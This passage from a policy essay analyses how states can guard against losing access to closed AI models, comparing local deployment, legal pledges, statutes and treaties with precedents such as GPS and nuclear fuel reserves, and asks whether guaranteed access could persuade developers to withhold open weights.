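Local machines also protect against shortages of computing power. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht notes that a country can't stockpile AI capability as it stockpiles oil, because every answer requires new computation. A provider short of chips might move capacity to customers it values more, as Anthropic did when it cut Windsurf's supply, but it can't reassign a server that a ministry owns. Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres and matching contracts for national security work, but thinks they only reduce the risk of a cut-off.

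Some local data centres give the customer much less control. By June 2026 OpenAI had 18 partnerships under its OpenAI for Countries programme, about half of which involved its Stargate data centre projects. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that in these deals OpenAI sells access to its models, not ownership of them. OpenAI had also decided on its own to shelve its British Stargate project, so a country may not get the data centre it was counting on.

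### How quickly a local model falls behind

Keeping a local model current may be a bigger problem for most customers than being cut off. Google Cloud's documentation for the connected version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already in the on-premises release that SiliconANGLE (2025) described in August 2025. Google announced newer Flash models for connected customers in April 2026, but only as a preview. Driggers says Cirrascale's customers get the full version of Gemini.

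The best open models trailed the best closed ones by roughly three to four and a half months in late 2026, by the estimates in the previous section. A local closed model that starts at the frontier therefore loses its advantage over open models after a few months without an update. From then on, a state could download a better open model, which nobody could switch off. The local closed model may still be cheaper to run, since Gemini fits on eight chips and Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3.

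A government that wanted to cut off an ally could start by blocking updates. Sending weights abroad, even in encrypted form, looks much more like an export than answering a prompt does, so Washington would have a stronger legal case for stopping new deliveries than it had for the June order. The benefits ministry could manage without updates for years. The cyber defence agency would keep the model it had on the day of the embargo, which might be very useful in the first weeks of a crisis but much less so a year later.

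Local deployment also weakens the safety case for closed models. On a disconnected machine, Google can't watch for misuse or quickly fix a newly discovered flaw. But sealed hardware makes it much harder for the customer to copy the weights or train the safeguards out, so Google gives up less control than it would with escrow. This may be a reasonable compromise for a vetted government agency.

### Microsoft's pledges and two disputes

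In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court to contest any order to suspend its operations in Europe. It also promised to put those operations under European oversight and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland. Amazon has made a similar commitment to contest suspension orders. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the companies' "sovereign" clouds remain subject to American law, since otherwise the companies would have no such orders to contest.

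Chavez thinks such measures can slow a cut-off, make it harder to hide and give the customer grounds to challenge it, but can't prevent it. If a sanctions order takes effect immediately, the provider has to obey it while arguing in court, unless a judge suspends the order. The pledge is most useful to a customer that can wait for the ruling or needs a few extra days to move to another model.

A dispute at the International Criminal Court (ICC) showed the limits of Microsoft's pledge to defend its European operations. The United States had sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, over its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and Khan reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the ICC had decided to disconnect him. According to Chavez, Microsoft later corrected this testimony, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan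 off or lose the service entirely. Microsoft's European operations continued as usual, so the pledge did little for Khan or the court. A government could cut off one ministry in the same way without ordering Microsoft to suspend anything else.

In the second dispute, Microsoft suspended services in July 2025 to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara said it had paid for the services and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The pledge to Europe did not cover an Indian company, but the dispute shows that a customer may get quick results in its own courts when the provider is free to restore service. The ICC had less room to argue, because American law bound Microsoft directly.

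European companies can also run the cloud themselves. In France, S3NS, which is majority-owned by the defence company Thales, runs a cloud built on Google's technology, and Bleu, a French joint venture, runs one built on Microsoft's. Meinhardt and colleagues describe this arrangement as protection against American demands for data. It protects less well against a cut-off because, as Chavez notes, even a European-owned service may run on American chips, software, models and updates. If an American developer had to withdraw its model, a French operator without the weights could not keep running it.

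### Limits written into law

Chavez sees an imbalance in American law, because the powers to sanction and to control exports are in permanent statutes, while most promises to use them sparingly are in executive orders or programmes that the next president can end. Existing export rules let the government revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice". Chavez therefore wants the proposed rules on cut-offs to eventually become statute.

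Anthropic has drafted a bill that would limit the government's power to block a model. The government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The company had been circulating the confidential bill in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

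The June order would probably have failed this test. Anthropic had found that other models could write the same exploit code, so the government would have struggled to convince a judge that catastrophe was imminent. The test would also make it harder to withdraw a model with a serious flaw that had not yet caused an emergency.

Foreign customers would benefit only if the rule also limited export controls and sanctions. An order that barred foreigners but left the model on sale to Americans might not count as blocking the model. The rule might not have helped Khan either, since the sanctions targeted a person rather than a product.

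Officials can also read a statute narrowly. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives the example of the War Powers Resolution, which requires presidents to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 American officials argued that air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities". A statute on access would face similar arguments about what counts as a cut-off, so its drafters would have to cover slower service, missing updates and sudden demands for licences as well as a complete shutdown.

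A law's protection also depends on who enforces it. Chavez takes the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as a warning that presidents have considerable power over the officials who apply the rules. A statutory review board for cut-offs would offer little protection if the president could replace its members with more agreeable ones. The Anthropic bill is stronger in this respect because it relies on a court, and presidents can't dismiss federal judges.

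But no Congress can stop a later one from changing the law. Congress could repeal the court test after a serious cyberattack, or add an exception for foreign users. Doing so would take time and votes, which is an improvement on June, when one department acted without consulting the others. That might reassure a state that rents a model for routine work, but a state planning for a crisis would have to assume that Congress could share the president's alarm.

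Europe can legislate without the United States, and the European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would sort services into four levels of assurance and require government agencies to use the higher levels for sensitive work. The Act would push agencies towards European-owned providers, but it couldn't oblige an American developer to supply them with a model.

### What a treaty could add

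A treaty would give Washington another reason to keep its word, because breaking it would damage relations with the other signatories. The treaty might also require a year's notice before a party could leave, long enough for the benefits ministry to move to another model. But trade agreements usually contain exceptions for national security, and Washington justified the June order on those grounds. A treaty with such an exception would offer little protection in the cases that worry allies most.

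The United States has accepted limits of this kind before. After The New York Times revealed in 2006 that the US Treasury was collecting European payment data from SWIFT, allied governments obtained European oversight of each request. But that agreement restricted what the United States could take from Europe, and Europeans could enforce it partly by withholding data. For an ally that loses access to a model, the only comparable things to withhold are the chipmaking equipment and computing capacity discussed earlier.

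Satellite navigation is a closer parallel. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. This was stronger than a promise of good behaviour, because a later president could not use equipment that the satellites lacked. But Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe responded by building Galileo, while Russia restored GLONASS and China developed BeiDou. They put the total cost in the tens of billions of dollars, and conclude that assurances about such a technology are never fully credible, even between allies. That may be too strong, since Europe also had industrial reasons to build Galileo, and most people in allied countries kept using GPS without worrying about it.

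### Comparing the protections

| Device | Against the company | Against its government | Against falling behind | Tried with a leading closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in escrow | Good, if an outsider certifies the cut-off | Weak if the government can forbid the release or threaten the agent | Weak, because the released copy ages | No known case |
| Local machine that must contact the provider | Weak, except against chip shortages | Weak | Fair while updates continue | Yes, but no known test in a government cut-off |
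| Disconnected local machine | Fairly good until the contract ends | Fair for the model already installed | Weak once updates stop | Yes, but no known test in a government cut-off |
| Pledge to contest orders | Limited to what the company promised | Weak, though it may cause delay | None | No known test |
| Statute limiting cut-offs | None, unless it also binds companies | Fairly good until Congress changes it | None, unless it covers new models | No, only a draft bill |
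| Treaty on access | None, unless it also binds companies | Fair, but weak if it has a security exception | None, unless it covers new models | No |

The untested arrangements could fail in ways that nobody has noticed yet. A state could cheaply test some of them in advance by asking an escrow agent to load a deposited model and run a few prompts, or by disconnecting its local machine for a month and restarting it several times. But it can't test how a president would decide or a judge would rule.

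A state could also combine local deployment with a modest legal promise from Washington that an order could stop new deliveries and updates to an ally but would leave installed models running, except where the ally had misused them. Washington has done something similar at its own discretion. Chavez notes that it let American customers of the Russian security company Kaspersky keep receiving updates for a time after a ban, and licensed the Chinese company Huawei to keep existing networks running.

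Washington might find this easier to accept than a promise never to order a cut-off, because it would keep control over its newest models. If Washington did order one, the ally's system would not stop working immediately, but it would lose its advantage over open models within months.

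## Could guaranteed access persuade a holdout not to release weights?

If Washington promised to leave an ally's installed models running, it would give up some control and might want something in return. It could ask the ally to stop backing open release, or ask a developer to keep its strongest weights private. Whether either would agree depends on what it would lose by doing so.

### What developers and states would give up

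Moonshot could keep its next model closed without losing secure access to it, because it would still hold the weights and could run the model for itself and its customers. It would lose the benefits of releasing the weights, which probably include foreign users who don't want to send their data to a Chinese company. Guaranteed access to Claude would not replace those users. It would only compensate Moonshot for keeping the model closed, and Anthropic is unlikely to offer it, because Anthropic excludes Chinese-controlled companies and Moonshot could use the access to train its next model.

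Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud, yet it has published the weights of its own Ergo model. It may partly want a fallback in case it loses access to Claude again, and it can also earn money when customers run open models on its machines. Access to the best closed models evidently does not remove a developer's other reasons to release weights.

A state that relies on downloading other people's models would lose its fallback if developers stopped publishing them. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by a co-author of the Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), shows how common this reliance is. The index covers 139 government-backed projects outside the United States and China, including 50 language models. Of the 40 model projects that disclose their approach, 19 build on existing open weights, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both, so more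 than half depend at least partly on weights published by others. For these states, a guarantee of access would have to replace the weights themselves, including the freedom to train them further on a national language.

Some states also host a developer. The United Arab Emirates has its Falcon models, and a group of British firms is building an open-weight national model for release in late 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A government in this position could ask its developer to keep a model closed and still use it at home, so it would need a foreign guarantee only because foreign models are better.

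China may restrict the publication of weights without receiving any guarantee of access. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* reports that Beijing has announced draft export controls that signal a possible move away from open weights. If Beijing goes ahead, states that rely on Chinese models will lose their supply of new ones and get nothing in exchange. CFG, a Brussels think tank, had already warned in *towards european open digital ecosystems* that using these models uncritically would replace one dependency with another.

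### The risk a state would accept

A simple model can show how much risk of losing access a state should accept. Suppose access to a closed AI model is worth *v* a year to the state, and the yearly chance of a permanent cut-off is λ. After a cut-off, the state pays *S* to switch to its fallback, which is then worth *F* in total. The state discounts the future at rate *r*. At 10%, for example, a gain of 100 every year forever is worth 1,000 today.

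Let *V* be the value of access today. Over a year, the state should earn a return of *rV* on it. That return consists of the year's gain, *v*, plus the chance of a cut-off multiplied by the change in value it would cause:

*rV* = *v* + λ(*F* − *S* − *V*)

Solving for *V* gives:

*V* = (*v* + λ(*F* − *S*)) / (*r* + λ)

Owned weights are worth *W* in total, after the cost of running them. The state does better with access as long as *V* is greater than *W*, which means that λ must be below:

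λ = (*v* − *rW*) / (*W* − *F* + *S*)

The top of this fraction is what the state gains each year by renting instead of owning. The bottom is how much worse off it is after a cut-off than if it had owned weights all along. With invented numbers of *v* = 100, *r* = 0.1 and *W* = 700, renting gains the state 30 a year, and the break-even risk depends on the other two quantities:

| Situation after a cut-off | Fallback (*F*) | Switching cost (*S*) | Highest acceptable yearly risk |
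|---|---|---|---|
| Good fallback | 600 | 50 | 20% |
| Weaker fallback | 300 | 50 | 6.7% |
| No fallback | 0 | 50 | 4% |
| Weaker fallback, with an attack during the switch | 300 | 1,400 | 1.7% |

In an earlier section's example, large penalties for breaking a promise reduced the yearly risk of a cut-off to 2% but could not reduce it further. A state that rents a model for routine work would accept that risk even without a fallback, but one that might be attacked while switching models would refuse, because its losses from switching would include the damage from the attack.

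### What happens to the fallback when publication stops

Suppose the guarantee leaves a yearly risk of 10%. With a fallback worth 600, access is worth 775 to the state, which prefers it to owned weights worth 700. But the fallback is worth that much because developers keep releasing new open models. If the guarantee persuades them to stop and the fallback's value drops to 300, access is worth only 625, and the state would regret having agreed. A guarantee with this level of risk is therefore acceptable to the state only if open releases continue.

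A more reliable guarantee would avoid this problem, since a risk below 6.7% is acceptable even with the weaker fallback. The provider could also supply the fallback by installing an older closed model on the state's machines, with the safeguards of local deployment. Woodward and Rogoyski want export deals to include "fallback purchase rights", but they do not say what the buyer would get. An older model is probably the easiest thing for a provider to give, because rivals learn less from it and its dangerous abilities are better understood.

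The state's bargaining position also weakens after publication stops, because its alternative to renting is then an ageing copy that nobody will replace. If this reduces the value of owned weights from 700 to 500, and the fallback is worth 300, the state will accept a yearly risk of up to 20%. Before the agreement, it would have accepted at most 6.7%. The provider could therefore weaken the guarantee, raise its prices or add conditions without driving the state away. This is the hold-up problem that Hart describes, except that the state loses its alternative by giving up support for open release. The state should settle the price and conditions before it agrees.

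Many states have little to offer in exchange for guaranteed access. A small country that neither funds nor hosts a developer can't stop the release of weights by changing its policy, and it can keep downloading open models whatever it promises. The United States would have little reason to bargain with such a country. The United States would need to persuade the countries whose money, chips or laws support the developers releasing near-frontier weights.

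### The threat to publish later

A developer that withholds a model can still publish the weights if the provider breaks its promise, and a state that can order its developer to publish has the same option. This threat of retaliation could make the guarantee more credible. If a government cut off France's access, for example, Mistral might publish its best model soon afterwards.

The threat is strongest when the withheld model is new. Over time, defenders use newer closed models to find and repair the flaws that the withheld model could exploit, and fewer customers would switch to it if it became free. Other developers can also build a similar model eventually. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor could train an equivalent model with an eighth of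 the computing after two years.

Suppose that publishing the weights would initially do the promiser 100 units of harm, and that this harm halves every eight months. If the promiser would gain 30 units by breaking its promise, the threat of publication deters it for about 14 months (100 × 2^(−14/8) ≈ 30). After that, it would gain more by cutting off access than it would lose from publication. The developer can renew the threat by training new models, but a state that accepted guaranteed access partly to avoid paying for such models would lose this option.

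Publishing the weights is also a clumsy way to retaliate, because the holdout can't take them back if the provider restores access, and the model would help criminals attack the holdout's own hospitals as well as American ones. The holdout could publish a smaller model first and keep its strongest in reserve, which would make its threat to release that one too easier to believe.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals that would give states a threat that does not fade in this way. States that agreed to limit AI would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. The proposals concern limits on AI development, but an ally could also use its key to protect its access to models, by blocking the provider's next training run. The threat would stay strong as long as the provider wanted to train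 new models. But Washington would be giving each partner a veto over its most important AI companies, and would probably want very strict limits on when partners could use it.

### Why Europe built Galileo anyway

Woodward and Rogoyski treat satellite navigation as a warning about assurances between allies, and the timing supports them. In 2007, the year the United States made its commitment on future GPS satellites, plans for private companies to help finance Galileo collapsed. European governments could have given up and relied on GPS, but they decided to pay for Galileo from public funds.

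This shows that a fairly strong assurance was not enough to make them stop. It does not prove that they distrusted the American promise, since they also wanted contracts for European space companies and a system under civilian control. Most other American allies never built a global navigation system, but few could have afforded one, and an assurance that satisfies only countries without an alternative is of little use for persuading holdouts.

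Guarantees of AI access may be even harder to believe. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. The alternative to relying on a guarantee is also much cheaper and faster. Europe spent billions of euros and more than a decade on Galileo before it offered its first services, whereas a ministry that already has the machines can download an open model in a day.

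Europe could use both systems, however. Ordinary phones combine GPS and Galileo, and Galileo gives allies a backup without making GPS less useful. A state can likewise rent access to the best closed model and keep an open one as a backup. A provider that asks the state to give up that backup is asking for more than Washington got from Europe, which kept Galileo.

### What happened with nuclear fuel

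Nuclear fuel is a closer precedent, because suppliers have offered it partly to discourage other states from enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that most reactors need, and the machines that do this can also produce material for bombs.

In the 1970s Iran lent $1 billion towards a uranium enrichment plant in France, run by a European consortium called Eurodif, and gained a right to about a tenth of the plant's output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled its purchases. It later asked for uranium, but France refused to deliver any. A settlement in 1991 returned Iran's money but gave it no fuel. Iranian officials have since cited the affair as proof that Iran can't rely on foreign suppliers.

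Eurodif explains only part of Iran's behaviour. Iran had cancelled its order first, and the secret enrichment work it began in the 1980s is hard to explain by a need for reactor fuel alone. Russia has since reliably supplied fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, yet Iran went on enriching uranium for years, apparently because it wanted the technology for other reasons as well. A guarantee of AI access would similarly do little to persuade a state that backs open release to spread its own technology or weaken American companies.

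The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan to make supply less political. The reserve has held about 90 tonnes since 2019, roughly enough to load one large reactor. A state that is complying with inspections can apply to buy from it if its normal supply fails for reasons other than an ordinary commercial dispute. The state does not have to give up enrichment. No state is known to have used the reserve or to have abandoned enrichment because of it.

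A reserve of AI models would be harder to maintain than a reserve of low-enriched uranium, which keeps for decades, because a stored model falls behind within months. A reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, which gives its owner time to find another supplier. An API customer that loses access doesn't have that time unless it has a local copy of a model.

The United Arab Emirates did give up uranium enrichment, in a nuclear agreement with the United States in 2009. It then built four reactors with a South Korean company and bought fuel from suppliers in several countries. The agreement lets the UAE ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour a better deal. Japan and Brazil, which can also buy foreign fuel, have kept their own enrichment plants.

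The Emirates had no enrichment industry to shut down and could buy fuel from several countries. A state without a frontier developer also has little to shut down, but very few countries sell the strongest closed models. States with developers are more like Japan and Brazil, because they would have to restrict an existing business. The Emirates' clause on better terms might be worth copying, since a state that accepts restraint early will want any better terms Washington later offers to tougher negotiators.

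The comparison with enrichment is also weak because a single publisher of open weights can supply everyone, however many others have agreed to stop, while each country that gives up enrichment leaves one fewer place where it could happen. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that open weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, because anyone can distribute them instantly as digital files. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely gave up by 2000, after the knowledge had spread through academic papers and open-source software.

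### Proposals that exchange access for restraint

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement loosely inspired by the nuclear bargain. The United States and its democratic allies, which contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain, would admit other states that regulate the most dangerous AI at home and help keep it from non-members. Members would share the benefits of AI, for example through subsidised access to frontier models, reserved computing capacity or cash. A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models.

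O'Keefe wants poorer countries to help design the benefits, partly because some of them feel that the IAEA's programmes fell short of their promises. But O'Keefe insists that the benefits be "robust to their defection", so that a state can't leave the agreement and keep the shared weights. API access therefore suits the provider, which can cut it off if the state cheats, while a copy of the weights suits the state, which can keep using it if the provider cheats. A sealed local model might be an acceptable compromise if an outside body decides who has broken the agreement.

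*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that leading states could make access conditional on joining international safety agreements. A state confident of receiving the benefits might gain more by cutting back its own AI programme than by joining an expensive race it would probably lose.

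They are unsure whether states would believe the promise. A state that plans around shared benefits can end up more vulnerable than before if the provider withdraws them. Rich countries also have a poor record with similar commitments. The United Nations asks them to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, exceeded this in 2023. The comparison is more relevant to deals that include large subsidies, because a provider that sells access earns money from it, unlike an aid donor.

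Access could also make a holdout more dangerous. Dennis and colleagues note that in some models of competition, the race intensifies when the leader shares technology and the gap narrows. A developer with guaranteed access to the best closed model could use it to write training code, or train its own model on the closed model's answers. It could keep its promise not to publish for a year while building a much stronger model that it might publish later. An agreement should therefore cover future models, and perhaps limit how the developer can use its access for training.

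A state may find it hard to accept a ban on building competing models. Dennis and colleagues warn that such conditions could prevent recipients from developing their own technology. The 23 national projects that build at least partly on open weights would be affected most, because they would lose both the weights they start from and the right to build a replacement. A narrower rule could let a state adapt a model for its own language and public services but forbid it to publish the result.

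Other proposals put pressure on states that refuse. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme where an international organisation would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. In the break-even calculation, this lowers the value of relying on owned weights, *W*, but leaves the risk of a cut-off unchanged. A state might join because staying out had become too expensive and still have good reason to distrust the promise of access.

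States might trust an international provider more. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative that would develop or acquire models and distribute them to its members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* described an allied partnership that, in one version, would give users in all member states access to a jointly trained model through a central API. Members could jointly set the rules for withdrawing access, but the host country could still give orders to whoever ran the servers. Keeping copies of the model in several countries would reduce this risk.

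### Reaching every publisher

Any agreement not to release weights would have to include China, because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Guaranteed access to American models would leave China in second place, since the United States would still decide what to build and when to share it. Beijing seems unlikely to close its own models in return for access alone.

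A proposal in Lawfare goes further, on the grounds that the United States could share each new model with China and lose almost nothing, because both countries can use it at once. That is true of copying the weights, but running them takes scarce chips. China might well value such an offer more than API access. But neither country could withdraw a model after sharing it, so each would have to trust the other with its newest and least understood system.

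The US government might also decide to support open release. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for making safer American open-weight models a national priority. If such models replaced Chinese ones, users might get better safeguards, at least until someone removed them through further training. But the US government could hardly pay other countries to stop publishing weights while encouraging its own companies to publish theirs.

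Even a generous offer might not persuade every developer. Suppose six developers can publish near-frontier models, and each has a 90% chance of accepting. If they decide independently, the chance that all six accept is only 53%. Beijing could help by deciding for all the Chinese developers, and if this left three independent decisions, the chance would rise to 73%. But each acceptance makes refusal more attractive to the remaining developers, because the last one to publish would have every user of open models to itself.

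Persuading only some developers would still slow the spread of new abilities. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model is about three months further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese one. If only the Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, attackers who rely on open models would at first wait about three months longer for new abilities. But as training became cheaper, more developers could reach any fixed level of ability, and each would have to be persuaded too.

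Persuading developers to delay publication might therefore be more realistic than asking them to stop. Zhipu has already delayed publication on a small scale by giving GLM-5.3 to trusted partners first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts closed models' lead at less than a year, so a six-month delay would extend it substantially. Defenders could use the time to repair flaws, and states would still receive new weights eventually.

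A delay would also reduce the fallback's value by less. If the value fell from 600 to 500 instead of 300, the state in the example could accept a yearly risk of 12%, so a guarantee with a 10% risk would still be good enough. If the provider broke its promise during the delay, the developer could publish the weights early, while the model was new enough for the threat to matter.
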